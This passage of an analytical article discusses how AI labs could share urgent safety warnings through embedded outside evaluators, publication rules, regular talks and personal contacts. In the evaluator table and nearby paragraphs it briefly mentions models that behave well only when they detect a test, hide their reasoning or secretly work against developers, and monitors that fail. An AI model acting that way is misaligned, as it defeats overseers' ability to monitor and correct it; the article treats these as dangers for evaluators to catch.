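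But a company that writes rules while looking for the source of a leak will probably make them strict. They could require so many approvals that nobody manages to send a warning in time, and the company could easily use any missed step as a reason to dismiss the sender. OpenAI also says it already had clear policies, while the three say they followed the "working norms of the time", which suggests that everyday practice was looser than the written rules. New rules would change little unless managers followed them as well.

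### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. A researcher who saw something alarming could then tell an approved outsider in the same office, without using Signal or breaking a confidence.

Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff what it calls "employee-like access", including hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees are meant to share information with METR, except on certain subjects such as model architectures (a model's basic design, including how information passes through it). Anthropic said it excluded these subjects because the risk of leaks was high, which is a realistic worry after OpenAI's experience with the Astra article.

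The exclusion covers the subject of the dispute at OpenAI. If Anthropic built a model that could reason at length without writing anything down, METR could still test how much of the reasoning people could read, and might find that they could read very little. It could then warn that the model was hard to monitor, but it might not be able to identify which part of the design was responsible, and another laboratory would need to know that to avoid the same mistake.

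OpenAI's November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive people, Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and Transluce examines how AI systems behave. The last column of the table is an inference about what each organisation might notice.

| Evaluator | Its work at OpenAI | A danger it might notice that other laboratories share |
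|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Tests whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | A model that learns to behave well only when it detects a test |
| Goodfire | Analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | A training method that changes what goes on inside a model before its behaviour changes |
| METR | Carries out two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A monitor that fails when training becomes much longer |
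| Transluce | Looks for gaps in OpenAI's tests of finished models | A fault that a widely used kind of test misses |

OpenAI says that assessors can get source code, training data and saved versions of its models, and can talk to the engineers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. Source code would normally reveal a good deal about a model's architecture, so OpenAI may let some assessors see architectural details that Anthropic keeps from METR, although OpenAI could still remove the relevant parts.

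The best argument for this arrangement is that METR works with both companies. If its staff at OpenAI found that a certain reward taught models to hide their reasoning, they would know that their colleagues at Anthropic should look for the same thing. Irregular, a contractor that tested models for several laboratories, was in a similar position during the summer's incidents. METR's staff would see more than Irregular's did, because they would be inside the companies during training and could ask the engineers what had changed.

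The companies are worried about this overlap. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, summarises a report based on two people who knew about the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would take secrets to another. They discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two laboratories at once.

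Such a ban would be a reasonable way to protect trade secrets, but it would also remove the person most likely to recognise the same danger at two companies. If it applied only to individuals, METR could keep separate teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a manager who heard about urgent problems from both. If it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose one company. Monitoring evaluators' conversations with staff could also do harm, because an employee is less likely to confide in an evaluator while a colleague takes notes.

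Another objection is control over publication. In September Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But Reuters' sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. One source thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that its established partners choose for themselves what to publish, but that evaluators still getting to know its models need its approval first. OpenAI denied seeking a say over entire reports. Its usual practice is to cut confidential details, and evaluators may tell readers if the cuts are large.

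OpenAI's position is reasonable if the cuts are narrow, since a reader who knows about a large cut can at least ask what was in it, but it is harder to judge in practice. After a separate pilot in which METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's safety systems, METR said that the company had redacted some of the findings it could share. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5. METR approved the final text, and working without pay gave it some independence.

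Money can compromise an evaluator in other ways. Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture could still be quick to report a serious fault to Anthropic, but it is less clear whether it would insist on warning Anthropic's competitors if Anthropic wanted to wait.

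For an urgent warning, permission to make a private call matters more than the right to publish. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack took weeks, and even an unedited report would be too slow for a training run that starts the next day. The reported negotiations were about what evaluators may publish. An agreement could separately allow an evaluator to warn a named engineer at another laboratory about an immediate danger, provided the evaluator tells the company being evaluated at the same time and shares only the technical detail the engineer needs. OpenAI and Anthropic would each give up some control but would also receive the other's warnings.

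### Regular talks and a standards body

Claims Journal reported that OpenAI had been in safety talks with Anthropic and Google for several weeks when Chris Lehane described them on 15 September. The talks therefore seem to have begun in August or a little earlier. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

The evidence for a joint standards body is weaker because it still depends on unnamed sources. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* cites them as saying that the three companies were discussing one before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. These may be the same talks that Lehane described on the record, but his reported remarks did not mention a standards body.

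Regular talks could help because a laboratory could mention a problem without first deciding that it was an emergency. Staff could compare odd results before knowing whether they were serious, with a lawyer present to stop anyone from discussing release dates. They would also learn who at each company could act on a problem. A standards body could add a shared definition of a serious problem, which would help an engineer who received a warning decide whether to wake someone.

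Who attends is an obvious difficulty, because policy chiefs and executives usually hear about a technical problem after the engineers do and have more reason to worry about how it makes the company look. Scheduled meetings also work poorly in emergencies. If the companies met weekly and dangers appeared at random, the average delay before the next meeting would be three and a half days. With monthly meetings, it would be about two weeks. The participants would need a way to reach each other between meetings and permission to use it.

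### Getting to know people before an emergency

In a letter of 1 December, Shaya Zarkesh urged Anthropic's staff to get to know people at other laboratories, because trust takes time. This proposal is simpler because staff can start without a company negotiating a contract or an evaluator moving into an office.

Past emergencies support the advice to some extent. Paul Vixie's reputation brought rival engineers together in 2008, and nobody can build a reputation like that after an incident has begun. The advice is also especially relevant to Anthropic, because many of its staff's old contacts at OpenAI are probably out of date, and new acquaintances could replace some of them.

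But the dismissals at OpenAI make this harder. An OpenAI researcher who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs after talking to an outsider may prefer not to have dinner with someone from Anthropic. That may be overcautious, since having dinner doesn't leak anything, but the researcher cannot easily find out what OpenAI allows. Closer ties would also give people more chances to reveal something confidential by accident, so OpenAI's security team would have some reason to worry.

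Zarkesh's advice would probably work best alongside a written rule. Korbak and Greenblatt had an approved reason to talk, and by Balesni's account so did he and Greenblatt, yet these contacts still ended in an investigation. Knowing somebody well did not help them predict which subjects, or which app, their employer would later object to. Anthropic's researchers could start by asking a manager which contacts with other laboratories the company already approves of, and by introducing its security engineers to those at other laboratories, since they are the most likely to need each other's phone numbers.
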